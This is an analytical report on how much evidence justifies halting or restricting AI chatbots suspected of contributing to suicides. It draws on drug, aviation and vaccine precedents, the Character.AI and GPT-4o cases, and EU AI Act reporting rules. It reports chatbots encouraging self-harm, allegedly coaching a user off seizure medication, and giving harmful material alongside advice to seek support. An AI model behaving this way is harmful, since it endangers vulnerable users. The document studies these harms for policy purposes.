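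Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a more careful way to read these databases. An analyst first writes a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the amount of harm and the amount of use separately, and sorts the trend into one of four categories:

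| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Use growing** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Use shrinking** | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to estimate either trend, the analyst says so and leaves the question unclassified.

Their main example concerns American users who seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. In one incident database, the count of matching harms rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all the increase came from two entries that weren't about individual people, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. In the OECD's database, after they removed duplicates and general articles, the count rose from one to four.

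They then estimated the totals from ChatGPT's weekly user numbers, the main chatbots' shares of web traffic, the American share of ChatGPT's users and OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent. Conversations of this kind rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those with a bad reply rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad reply fell from 60 to 33 per cent. They classified the trend as "mitigating". Their statistical model gave that category a weight of 59 per cent, against 10 per cent for "escalating" and 32 per cent for "unclassifiable".

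The totals are probably far too high because Mengesha and colleagues took the failure rates from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations. OpenAI says it chose these conversations to provoke failures and that they don't represent ordinary use. A decline in deaths is easier to believe, because OpenAI also estimated that bad replies about suicide and self-harm in real conversations had fallen by 65 per cent. But OpenAI made that measurement itself, and fewer bad replies mean fewer deaths only if the replies were causing deaths.

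### The antidepressant warning

Antidepressants are the closest precedent, because doctors faced reports of suicidal behaviour among people already at risk of it. In 1990 three American clinicians, Martin Teicher, Carol Glod and Jonathan Cole, described six patients who had become intensely preoccupied with suicide after starting fluoxetine, sold as Prozac. Depression itself causes suicidal thoughts, so the reports were weak evidence that the drug was the cause. In 1991 advisers to the FDA found no credible evidence that antidepressants caused suicidal behaviour.

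The question came up again in 2003, when GlaxoSmithKline gave the FDA results from its trials of paroxetine in children. The company had recorded suicidal events under "emotional lability", a heading that also covered ordinary changes of mood. An FDA reviewer asked for the details, and the company counted the suicidal events again and found more among children on the drug than among those on placebo. That June, the British regulator advised doctors not to prescribe paroxetine to under-18s with depression.

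The FDA asked other manufacturers for their paediatric data, but it didn't trust how the events had been labelled. Vague headings might hide some suicidal events, and one child recorded as having attempted suicide had slapped herself in the face. The agency asked a group at Columbia University to reclassify the events. The group's experts read descriptions of 427 of them without knowing which patients had received a drug or a placebo.

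Andrew Mosholder, an FDA epidemiologist, had meanwhile analysed the companies' own classifications and concluded by early 2004 that the drugs raised the risk. His superiors didn't let him present that conclusion at a public meeting in February because they wanted to wait for the reclassified data, which later supported him. Waiting gave the FDA a much firmer result, but for several months doctors went on prescribing the drugs without a warning that one of its own experts thought justified.

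The FDA pooled 24 trials of nine antidepressants, with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4 per cent of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent of those on placebo. *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs* (Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, 2006) reports a relative risk of 1.95 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). The trials assigned patients to drug or placebo at random, so the patients' earlier distress couldn't explain the difference.

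Nobody in the trials died by suicide, but the trials lasted only 4 to 16 weeks. Even if the children's risk had been ten times the invented baseline of 10 per 100,000 a year, we would have expected only about one death. The trials established that the drugs increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people, but not whether they increased suicides.

In September 2004 the FDA's advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. The agency ordered it the following month but left the drugs on the market, and in 2007 it extended the warning to people aged 18 to 24. *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone and colleagues, 2009) helps explain why the earlier doubts had lasted so long. In trials with nearly 100,000 adults, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour on a drug were about 1.6 times those on placebo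 among people under 25, though this could be chance. The odds were about 0.8 times those on placebo between 25 and 64, and 0.4 times from 65, so an analysis of all adults as one group would have found no increase.

People still dispute what the warning did. *Early Evidence on the Effects of Regulators' Suicidality Warnings on SSRI Prescriptions and Suicide in Children and Adolescents* (Gibbons et al., 2007) reported that prescriptions for young people fell by about 22 per cent in the United States and the Netherlands. American youth suicides rose by 14 per cent between 2003 and 2004. Critics replied that American prescriptions hardly fell in 2004, the year suicides rose, and fell sharply only in 2005, when suicides did not rise. This is a serious problem for the claim that the fall in prescriptions led to more suicides, since it can't have caused deaths that came before it.

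*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu and colleagues, 2014) used better data, from 11 health-care organisations. After the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31 per cent lower than the earlier trend predicted. An indirect measure of suicide attempts, taken from hospital codes, was 22 per cent higher. Suicide deaths didn't change detectably. Critics objected that the codes missed most attempts and included many events that weren't attempts. *Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the most rigorous studies and concluded that the warnings had reduced treatment and increased suicides.

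The evidence that the warnings reduced treatment is strong, but the evidence that they caused deaths is weaker because it comes from trends over years in which much else changed. The FDA could establish the drugs' effect with randomised trials, but no such trial tested the effect of the warnings.

### Studies that could settle the question for chatbots

The antidepressant question was settled with randomised trials that the drug companies already had on file. AI companies may have comparable data, because they often test a new version on some users before releasing it to everyone, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. If they choose those users at random and record who they were, researchers could later compare what happened to them with what happened to users who kept the old version.

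Such a study needs a more common outcome than death. WHO notes that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it. Using hospital treatment for a suicide attempt as the outcome could cut the number of people needed by up to a factor of 20, depending on how many attempts reach a hospital. At the invented baseline, detecting a doubled risk would take about 12,000 people in each group instead of 240,000, and detecting a 10 per cent rise about 800,000 instead of 16 million. The largest chatbots have enough users to supply either number within days, so the main obstacle would be the privacy of chats and hospital records.

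If a company didn't randomise, researchers could still compare the same users before and after a model changed. The GPT-4o update reached up to 500 million weekly users and lasted about five days. At the world rate, about 620 of them would die by suicide in five days. If the update had raised the risk by 10 per cent straight away, there would have been about 60 extra deaths, roughly two and a half times the usual chance variation. A rise of 1 per cent would have added about six deaths, too few to detect. Because the update came out in April, and suicides in northern countries tend to rise in spring, researchers would also need to compare its users with people who used something else that week.

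A lasting improvement allows deaths to be compared over a longer period. If bad replies had been causing 5 per cent of the 108,000 baseline deaths, a 65 per cent fall in such replies would prevent about 3,500 deaths a year, which should be visible if someone could connect accounts to death records. If bad replies had been causing 1 per cent, the same fall would prevent about 700 deaths a year, a change small enough that ordinary drift in the number of deaths could hide it.

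Researchers would also have to find out what had changed between the versions. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on tests in which Transluce, a research organisation, found that chatbots were getting better at identifying suicide risk. But the chatbots also increasingly combined helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply, for example by advising users to seek support and then giving them the dangerous material they had asked for. If deaths stayed the same after such an update, we wouldn't know whether replies have no effect on deaths or whether the improvement and the remaining fault had cancelled each other out.

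Another design studies people who have attempted suicide and agree to share their chat histories. Researchers would compare each person's conversations in the days before the attempt with their conversations a month or two earlier. Lasting differences between people, such as a history of depression or a troubled family, then can't explain the result. A sudden crisis still could, because it might lead someone both to open the chatbot more often and to attempt suicide. Researchers could check for this by also looking at the person's web searches and messages to friends. If these had increased along with chatbot use, the crisis would be the more likely explanation. If the chatbot's replies had become more encouraging of suicide before the user's messages became darker, that would suggest that the chatbot contributed.

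Psychiatric services could also ask every patient about chatbot use and then follow all of them, instead of searching the notes for chance mentions. Case reports would help researchers decide what to ask. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes Østergaard's proposal to start with case reports, because clinicians can confirm the diagnosis and the order of events. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, the clinicians judged that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. They add that only population studies can show how common such harms are.

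A study that found no effect would rule out only effects large enough for it to detect. If researchers followed 240,000 users and as many comparable non-users for a year and found no difference in suicides, a doubled risk would be unlikely, but a 10 per cent rise would remain quite possible. Among 1.2 billion users, a 10 per cent rise would mean 10,800 more deaths a year.

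## What it costs to halt too soon or too late

How much evidence a halt requires depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

Let p be the probability that the system is causing the harm, and let H be the loss from a mistaken halt. Let M be the loss from a missed harm, meaning how much worse things turn out if a harmful system keeps running than if someone halts it.

| | The system is harmful (probability p) | The system is harmless (probability 1 − p) |
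|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | H |
| Keep running | M | 0 |

The expected cost of halting is (1 − p) × H, and the expected cost of carrying on is p × M. Halting is therefore better when

> p × M > (1 − p) × H, or p / (1 − p) > H / M

The left side of the second inequality is the odds that the system is harmful. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the operator should halt when p is above 50 per cent, which is the standard of proof in civil courts. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a needless halt, the operator should halt when p is above 10 per cent.

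A halt usually does some harm even when the suspicion is right, so M must be net of that harm. For the companion feature in the earlier example, H is 0.1 deaths a month and M is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, which again gives a threshold of 5 per cent.

### A full withdrawal and a two-week restriction

Suppose an operator suspects that its chatbot's companion mode contributes to suicides, mostly among teenagers. It could withdraw the whole chatbot for six months while somebody investigates, or close companion mode to under-18s for two weeks. All the numbers here are invented:

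| | Withdraw everything for six months | Close companion mode to minors for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented if the suspicion is right | 39 | 2 |
| Deaths the halt causes either way (H) | 26 | 0.1 |
| Net cost of a missed harm (M) | 13 | 1.9 |
| H / M | 2 | 0.05 |
| Halt if p is above | 67% | 5% |

If p is 20 per cent, withdrawing the whole chatbot would prevent about 8 deaths on average and cause 26. Restricting only companion mode would prevent 0.4 and cause 0.1, so the operator should do that and leave the rest of the chatbot on.

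Most of the difference comes from whom the restriction covers. It applies where the suspected harm is concentrated and does not restrict adults who use the chatbot for medical questions or for company. Shortening the full withdrawal to two weeks would leave the threshold at 67 per cent, because the shorter withdrawal would prevent 3 deaths and cause 2.

A short halt can be justified on weaker evidence than a long one if the harm from halting grows faster than the length of the halt. A student, for example, can put off an essay for two weeks but not for a year. A fixed end date also keeps a mistaken halt from continuing indefinitely. But some harms don't depend on how long the halt lasts, such as the shock to a user who is in crisis on the night a chatbot disappears.

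The table counts only deaths, so it leaves out what everyone else loses. Suppose 5 million minors would each pay a dollar to keep companion mode for those two weeks. American transport officials value a prevented death at about $13 million when they assess safety measures, so the minors' loss is equivalent to about 0.4 deaths. Including it raises the restriction's threshold from 5 to about 24 per cent, so a p of 20 per cent no longer justifies the restriction. If 100 million users would each pay $10 to avoid losing the whole chatbot for six months, their loss is equivalent to 77 deaths, and the full withdrawal would do more harm than good even if the suspicion were certainly right. Regulators have to decide how much inconvenience to impose on millions of people to save one life even if they refuse to put a price on a death, which many people dislike doing.

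### When waiting is worth the cost

Now suppose the suspicion concerns companion mode for adults. Leaving it on costs 2 deaths a month if it is harmful, and switching it off costs 1 death a month if it is harmless, so the threshold is one in three. The operator puts p at 30 per cent. A three-month study would settle the question. Here are the expected deaths from wrong decisions over two years:

| Choice | Expected deaths |
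|---|---|
| Keep it on, no study | 0.3 × 48 = 14.4 |
| Switch it off, no study | 0.7 × 24 = 16.8 |
| Study, keeping it on meanwhile | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 |
| Study, switching it off meanwhile | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 |

The study matters far more than getting the immediate decision right. That would hold even if the study gave the wrong answer one time in ten, because the total with companion mode left on would still be only about 4.5 deaths.

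Whether to wait for more data and whether to leave the system on meanwhile are separate decisions, though people often treat waiting as a reason to leave it on. At 30 per cent the operator should leave companion mode on during the study. At 40 per cent the operator should switch it off, because the expected deaths over three more months would be 2.4 with it on and 1.8 with it off.

Waiting for more evidence helps only if that evidence could change the decision. Ten more newspaper stories about suicides won't help if such stories would be about as common with a harmless chatbot. Waiting is also a poor choice if nobody has started a study, because the wait is then indefinite.

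A halt can prevent researchers from gathering evidence, because they can't observe what companion mode does if nobody can use it. The randomised trial suggested earlier would avoid this, and if the mode is harmful, the trial would immediately protect half of the users.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. A faulty sensor had led MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recover, but FlightGlobal notes that the order didn't mention MCAS.

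On 3 December the FAA projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if pilots had these instructions but Boeing never corrected the software, The Columbian reports. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that the FAA assumed a future fleet of 4,800 planes and expected a fix by July 2019. The agency let the planes fly in the meantime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, and three days later the FAA grounded the fleet. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the grounding lasted 20 months, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

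The committee called the decision to keep flying a gamble and calculated that the projection meant a fatal crash every two years. But that average is for a much larger future fleet of 4,800 planes. If each plane flew for 30 years, there would be one crash for about every 9,400 years of service by a single plane. With roughly 400 planes in service for the eight months until the fix, the chance of a crash would be about 3 per cent, and the expected number of deaths would be 5.

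A grounding could have caused that many deaths, so the decision was close by the FAA's own numbers. If it had led a million people to drive 500 miles each, alone in their cars, about five would have died at the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The numbers were far too optimistic because the FAA assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS misfired. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react and found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing hadn't told the FAA. If one crew in ten would have failed, the chance of a crash before the fix rises to about 25 per cent, with 54 expected deaths, and grounding is clearly better.

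Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian how such a figure can arise. For a different analysis, he asked several FAA pilots how often crews would fail to respond to a fault. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100. Anyone estimating a threshold for a chatbot will face the same problem with less experience to draw on, so an operator should check whether its decision changes when it multiplies its least certain number by ten.

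The crash itself was evidence that the estimate was too low. The MAX had been in service for about 17 months and its fleet had grown to some 240 planes, which adds up to very roughly 150 years of service across all the planes. One crash in 150 years is about 60 times the rate the FAA later assumed. A single crash is weak evidence about a rate, and the instructions to pilots should have helped, but cutting the crash rate sixtyfold was a lot to expect from them.

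The FAA's rule requires it to issue at least an order to airlines when the projected risk exceeds 0.02. The projection of 15.4 was 770 times that, but the FAA had already issued an order in November, and the rule set no threshold for grounding planes. The transport department's inspector general later found that the agency's steps were in line with its usual process, according to HSToday.

After the second crash the FAA waited for data again. China, Britain, Germany and many other countries had grounded the plane by 12 March, but the FAA said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". AP (2023) reports that some FAA engineers wanted to ground the plane but senior officials overruled them. That same day an FAA engineer drafted an analysis that, according to Shepardson, suggested a 25 per cent chance of another accident within 60 days. At that rate, keeping the world fleet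 flying for three days carried about a 1.4 per cent risk of another accident, or nearly three expected deaths.

On 13 March new satellite data and a part found at the crash site showed that the two flights had been similar, and the FAA grounded the planes within hours. Investigators could have collected this decisive evidence just as well if the planes had already been grounded.

### Japan and the HPV vaccine

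The human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine prevents most cervical cancers. Japan began paying for it in 2010, and about 70 per cent of eligible girls received it. In March 2013 a leading newspaper described a girl who had trouble walking and doing arithmetic after her vaccination, and other reports of pain and uncontrollable movements followed. A government committee examined the cases in May and found no sign that the vaccine was responsible, but in June it suspended the official recommendation.

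This was milder than a halt, because girls could still get the vaccine free. But coverage fell below 1 per cent within a year, and the recommendation didn't return until 2022.

Modelling predicts that the years of suspension from 2013 to 2019 will lead to 24,600 to 27,300 extra cases of cervical cancer and 5,000 to 5,700 extra deaths over the lifetimes of women born between 1994 and 2007. Almost all of those deaths would come decades later, so they were not visible in 2013, when girls in pain were being shown on television. *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void Left by Suspension* already provides some direct evidence of harm, reporting that women who missed the vaccine have more infections with the most dangerous types of the virus and more abnormal screening results at ages 20 and 21.

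Those figures probably overstate the effect of the suspension, because they compare what happened with a scenario in which coverage stayed at 70 per cent. The newspaper stories would have put some parents off even if the government had kept recommending the vaccine. Ellingson, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*, describe a similar scare in Denmark, where coverage fell by about half. If Japanese coverage would have halved without the suspension, the suspension accounts for about half of the modelled deaths, or some 2,500. Its share could be larger, because Danish coverage was back at 89 per cent by 2024, after a national campaign, while Japan's had reached only 39 per cent.

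A suspension of a few weeks would have done little direct harm, because most girls could have had the vaccine a month later. The actual suspension did harm because it lasted so long. The government called it temporary, but according to *Dynamic changes in Japan's prevalence of abnormal findings in cervical cytology*, it was to last until officials could give the public appropriate information. Nobody could check whether they had met that condition. In December 2013 the committee concluded that the symptoms were unrelated to the vaccine and came close to restoring the recommendation, but hostile headlines and pressure from a victims' group stopped it. Ellingson and colleagues say this happened repeatedly for years.

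According to the same modelling, failing to restore the vaccine recommendation in 2020 would eventually lead to 700 to 800 more deaths among girls who were 12 that year alone. A catch-up programme can reach some of the women who missed the vaccine, but the vaccine works less well in those who already have the virus.

### A ten-day pause

On 13 April 2021, American health officials recommended a pause in the use of Johnson and Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Marks and Schuchat (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, explained that six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare and severe blood clot, out of more than 6.8 million doses given, or fewer than one case per million. The officials lifted the pause on 23 April.

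If there had been no other vaccine, the pause would have been hard to defend. About 700 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19, or two in every million people. Delaying a million vaccinations by ten days could have led to around 20 deaths, while preventing perhaps one clot. But two other vaccines were available, and Johnson and Johnson's made up less than 5 per cent of the doses given, so most people could switch.

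The pause also produced useful information and did little harm. Millions of people had already had the vaccine, so more cases could be found while nobody new received it. By 23 April officials knew of 15, all in women and nearly all under 50. Doctors had also learned that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. Regulators let vaccination resume with a warning, and in 2022 they restricted the vaccine to adults who couldn't or wouldn't take a different one.

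Critics feared that the pause would put people off vaccines altogether. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) analysed online surveys of 56,193 unvaccinated American adults. The share who were hesitant or opposed rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off.

This evidence is reassuring but weak. Only 5 to 7 per cent of the people invited took part, and there was no comparison group. Some of the rise in hesitancy before the pause must also have come from willing people getting vaccinated, which left a more reluctant group unvaccinated. Among Hispanic, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling before the pause and rose during it.

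Europe provides a better comparison, because only some countries paused AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* found no significant difference in later vaccination between countries that paused and those that didn't. But people may have switched brands. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites research showing that Italy's suspension moved people towards Pfizer's vaccine.

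A short pause with a quick, public investigation therefore doesn't seem to do much lasting damage to trust. The Japanese suspension lasted almost nine years, and officials kept it in place after their own advisers found no link. An operator that wants its halt to resemble the American pause should announce at the start what it is looking for and when it will decide.

### What chatbot users stand to lose

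To put a value on H in the formula for a chatbot, we need to know how much good the chatbot does. The best evidence is about chatbots built for therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested one called Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Half used it for four weeks and half went on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point depression scale fell by an average of 6.1 points for those who used Therabot and 2.6 points for those on the waiting list.

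That is a large effect, but people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look better than it is. The trial also excluded people who were actively suicidal. Staff read the conversations, stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and corrected the chatbot's replies 13 times. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't supervise conversations that closely.

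Older therapy chatbots, many of which chose from replies people had written, have also shown benefits. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health and well-being* (Li et al., 2023) pooled 15 randomised trials and found a moderate reduction in symptoms of depression. These results are a good reason to exempt purpose-built therapy chatbots from a halt aimed at general ones, but weak evidence that ChatGPT helps anyone.

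For general chatbots and companions, the evidence is weaker. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues) found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. That short-term benefit may not last, though. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier and spent less time with other people, but loneliness may have led them to use it more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it couldn't show whether they would have been better off without it.

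In a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 (McBain and colleagues, 2025), about 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93 per cent of those had found it at least somewhat helpful. But bad advice can feel helpful if it is flattering. The accounts of the 30 Replika users who credited the app with stopping a suicide attempt are more directly relevant, but just as hard to check.

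None of these studies measured deaths, and even a tiny effect per person could matter a great deal. If ChatGPT's replies kept alive one in 100,000 of the roughly 1.8 million people a week who have suicidal conversations with it, switching it off would lead to 18 more deaths a week. If the replies instead caused deaths at that rate, switching it off would prevent 18. No existing trial comes close to detecting an effect that small. We therefore don't know whether a full withdrawal would save lives or lose them, which is a good reason to prefer restricting features that few people depend on.

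### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, has tightened its restrictions in stages. After Megan Garcia's son died in February 2024, it removed the character he had been talking to. That December, with several lawsuits under way, it introduced a separate model with stricter filters for under-18s, and notices after an hour of continuous use. In October 2025 it announced that from 25 November minors could no longer have open-ended conversations with its characters, though they could still read their old chats and make videos.

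The company said it was responding to news reports and regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter. It was also concerned about how open-ended chat might affect them even if its filters worked perfectly. It did not concede that the app had caused a death. Its decision resembles the formula because it withdrew one feature from one group without proving the danger. But the ban came 21 months after the death. If the suspicion was right, teenagers were exposed to the danger throughout that time, and if it was wrong, the ban took away something they valued.

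The company phased the feature out over about four weeks, with a daily time limit, and apologised to its younger users. Some of them wrote online that they were losing a friend or a source of comfort, while others thought the ban was for the best. These reactions show that the ban took away something some users valued, but not whether anyone came to harm.

Nobody appears to have published data on how those teenagers fared afterwards. Researchers could estimate the ban's effect by comparing users who were 17 on the day it began with users who had just turned 18. The two groups should be very similar, except that only the older users could still use the chats. If hospital visits for self-harm fell among the 17-year-olds but not the 18-year-olds, the ban probably helped. Researchers would also have to find out how many 17-year-olds had lied about their age or moved to another chatbot.

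The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing development costs, possible liability from lawsuits and the attention of regulators. Minors were a small share of its users, so the bankruptcy should not be counted as a cost of the ban. But a company in financial trouble bears the lost revenue from a halt and only part of the harm from a death. This gives it a reason to underestimate M and overestimate H, which is an argument for letting someone else set the threshold.

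### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it removed the model on 13 February. Bowen Wan's death did not prompt the removal. She was still alive when OpenAI announced it, a medical examiner estimated that she died on 12 February, and her parents didn't sue until 27 October. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) mentions the dates of her death and the removal together, so a reader could easily conclude that one caused the other.

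In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models now had the warmth and creativity its admirers had asked for. OpenAI gave no safety reason, but it already faced lawsuits over GPT-4o, so safety may have played some part.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o once before, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says that some had grown attached to the model's people-pleasing style. Critics thought that same style was dangerous, which makes it hard to measure H by how loudly users complain. If OpenAI had not reversed its decision, Wan could not have used GPT-4o in ChatGPT in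 January 2026, although another model might have given her similar advice.

If the 0.1 per cent figure applies to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, it amounts to 900,000 people. Nobody seems to have measured how they fared after the retirement. The closest evidence comes from February 2023, when Replika's maker removed the app's erotic role play. De Freitas and colleagues, in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that users felt their companion had become someone else, and many mourned it. Moderators of one user forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. The people who write in such forums are probably the most upset, so this doesn't show how a typical user reacted. But it suggests that an operator should offer support when it withdraws a companion.

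Advance notice helps attached users prepare, but the system keeps running during that time. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, which is reasonable for a model that is merely out of date. Wan was still taking some of her medication when the notice period began, and she died just before it ended. An operator that withdraws a model because it may be dangerous could immediately switch off the riskiest uses, such as advice on reducing prescribed drugs, and give notice only for the rest.

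The retirement was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) says that GPT-4o remained available through the company's developer interface, so other companies could keep building products with it. Because few people used the model, this made little difference to most customers. If OpenAI had been withdrawing GPT-4o for safety, it would also have needed to find out which of those products were companions or gave medical advice, and cut them off.

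## Who must prove the link, and what current laws require

OpenAI retired GPT-4o by its own choice and on its own timetable. The law can intervene after a death in three ways, which people often confuse. It can require the company to report the death, allow an authority to order a halt, or make the company pay the family. Each has its own causal question and standard of proof, so one death can trigger one of them and not the others:

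| | What must connect the system to the harm | How sure someone has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Report a death (EU, high-risk AI systems) | The system "directly or indirectly" led to the death | The company suspects it |
| Order a halt (EU) | The system endangers people and breaks the rules, whether or not anyone has died | An authority has good reason to see a danger, then finds a breach |
| Suspend a driverless taxi permit (California) | The cars are unsafe, or the company misrepresented safety information | The motor vehicles department decides |
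| Pay damages (EU) | A defect caused the death | The national civil standard, with presumptions that can help the family |
| Pay damages (California) | A defect or carelessness was a substantial factor in the death | More likely than not |

A company that reports a death has not admitted causing it, and a court that awards damages may leave the product on sale.

### The EU's duty to report

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including a person's death. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must report serious incidents to the authorities. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, sets three outer deadlines:

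- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a breach that harms people across several countries
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

The provider often has to report sooner. It must report most incidents immediately after establishing a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, but it must report a death as soon as it suspects a link. This low standard makes sense because a mistaken report does far less harm than a mistaken halt. The provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

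The ten days run from the day the provider becomes aware of the "serious incident", which leaves a gap because a death is a serious incident only if the system led to it. A company that hears of a user's death but hasn't read the conversations could argue that it isn't yet aware of a serious incident. On that reading, it may never have to report the death if it never reads them. The American rule for automated cars avoids this problem because a crash counts if the automation was on in the previous 30 seconds, whether or not anyone suspects the automation caused it.

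After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, but it doesn't need their permission, so it can still fix a dangerous fault quickly. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an incident "directly or indirectly" causes harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This is the but-for test. Because it applies to the harm in its concrete form, it also covers a death that the chatbot only hastened.

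An AI system can cause harm indirectly, through someone else's decision. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. In none of the examples does the user make the fatal decision, so it is unclear how the draft applies to suicide. The draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes incidents due to unexpected use. OpenAI could hardly call conversations about suicide unexpected, since it has published an estimate of how many users have them each week.

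Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system and one cause. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that interact, but the same problem could arise when someone in distress consults two chatbots separately. If either chatbot alone would have been enough to cause the person's death, each company could conclude under the but-for test that it has nothing to report, because the death would have happened without its chatbot.

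The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft did not appear until that September. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one, so this reading of causation is still a proposal.

### Why most chatbots fall outside the high-risk rules

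The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and running critical infrastructure. Conversation and companionship are not on the list. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that chatbots mainly have to tell users they are dealing with AI.

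Emotion recognition is on the list, but the European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as covering only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The definition therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that infers despair from typed messages, although it might cover one that does so from the user's voice. Article 73 also doesn't cover driverless cars, because the EU regulates vehicle safety separately. A death involving an AI medical device is reportable under medical device law instead.

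The high-risk rules have also been delayed. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover, they start on 2 August 2028. The delayed provisions include a provider's duty to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and the duty of a business using a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to think it dangerous. The duty to suspend is close to the view that credible warning signs are enough to halt a system.

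Article 73 probably has no practical effect until December 2027, even though it is in Chapter IX of the Act and the delay, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, is in Chapter III. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III.

A separate duty already covers the models behind the largest chatbots. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets more precise deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code allows 10 days to report a death or a reasonable suspicion that the model caused one, with updates every four weeks.

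On its face, that would cover a single suicide in Europe if OpenAI reasonably suspected that ChatGPT had contributed. But the code is mostly about catastrophes, and it isn't clear that the AI Office expects reports of suicides. Even the July break-in at Hugging Face was not clearly reportable. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was, but that future incidents may not be.

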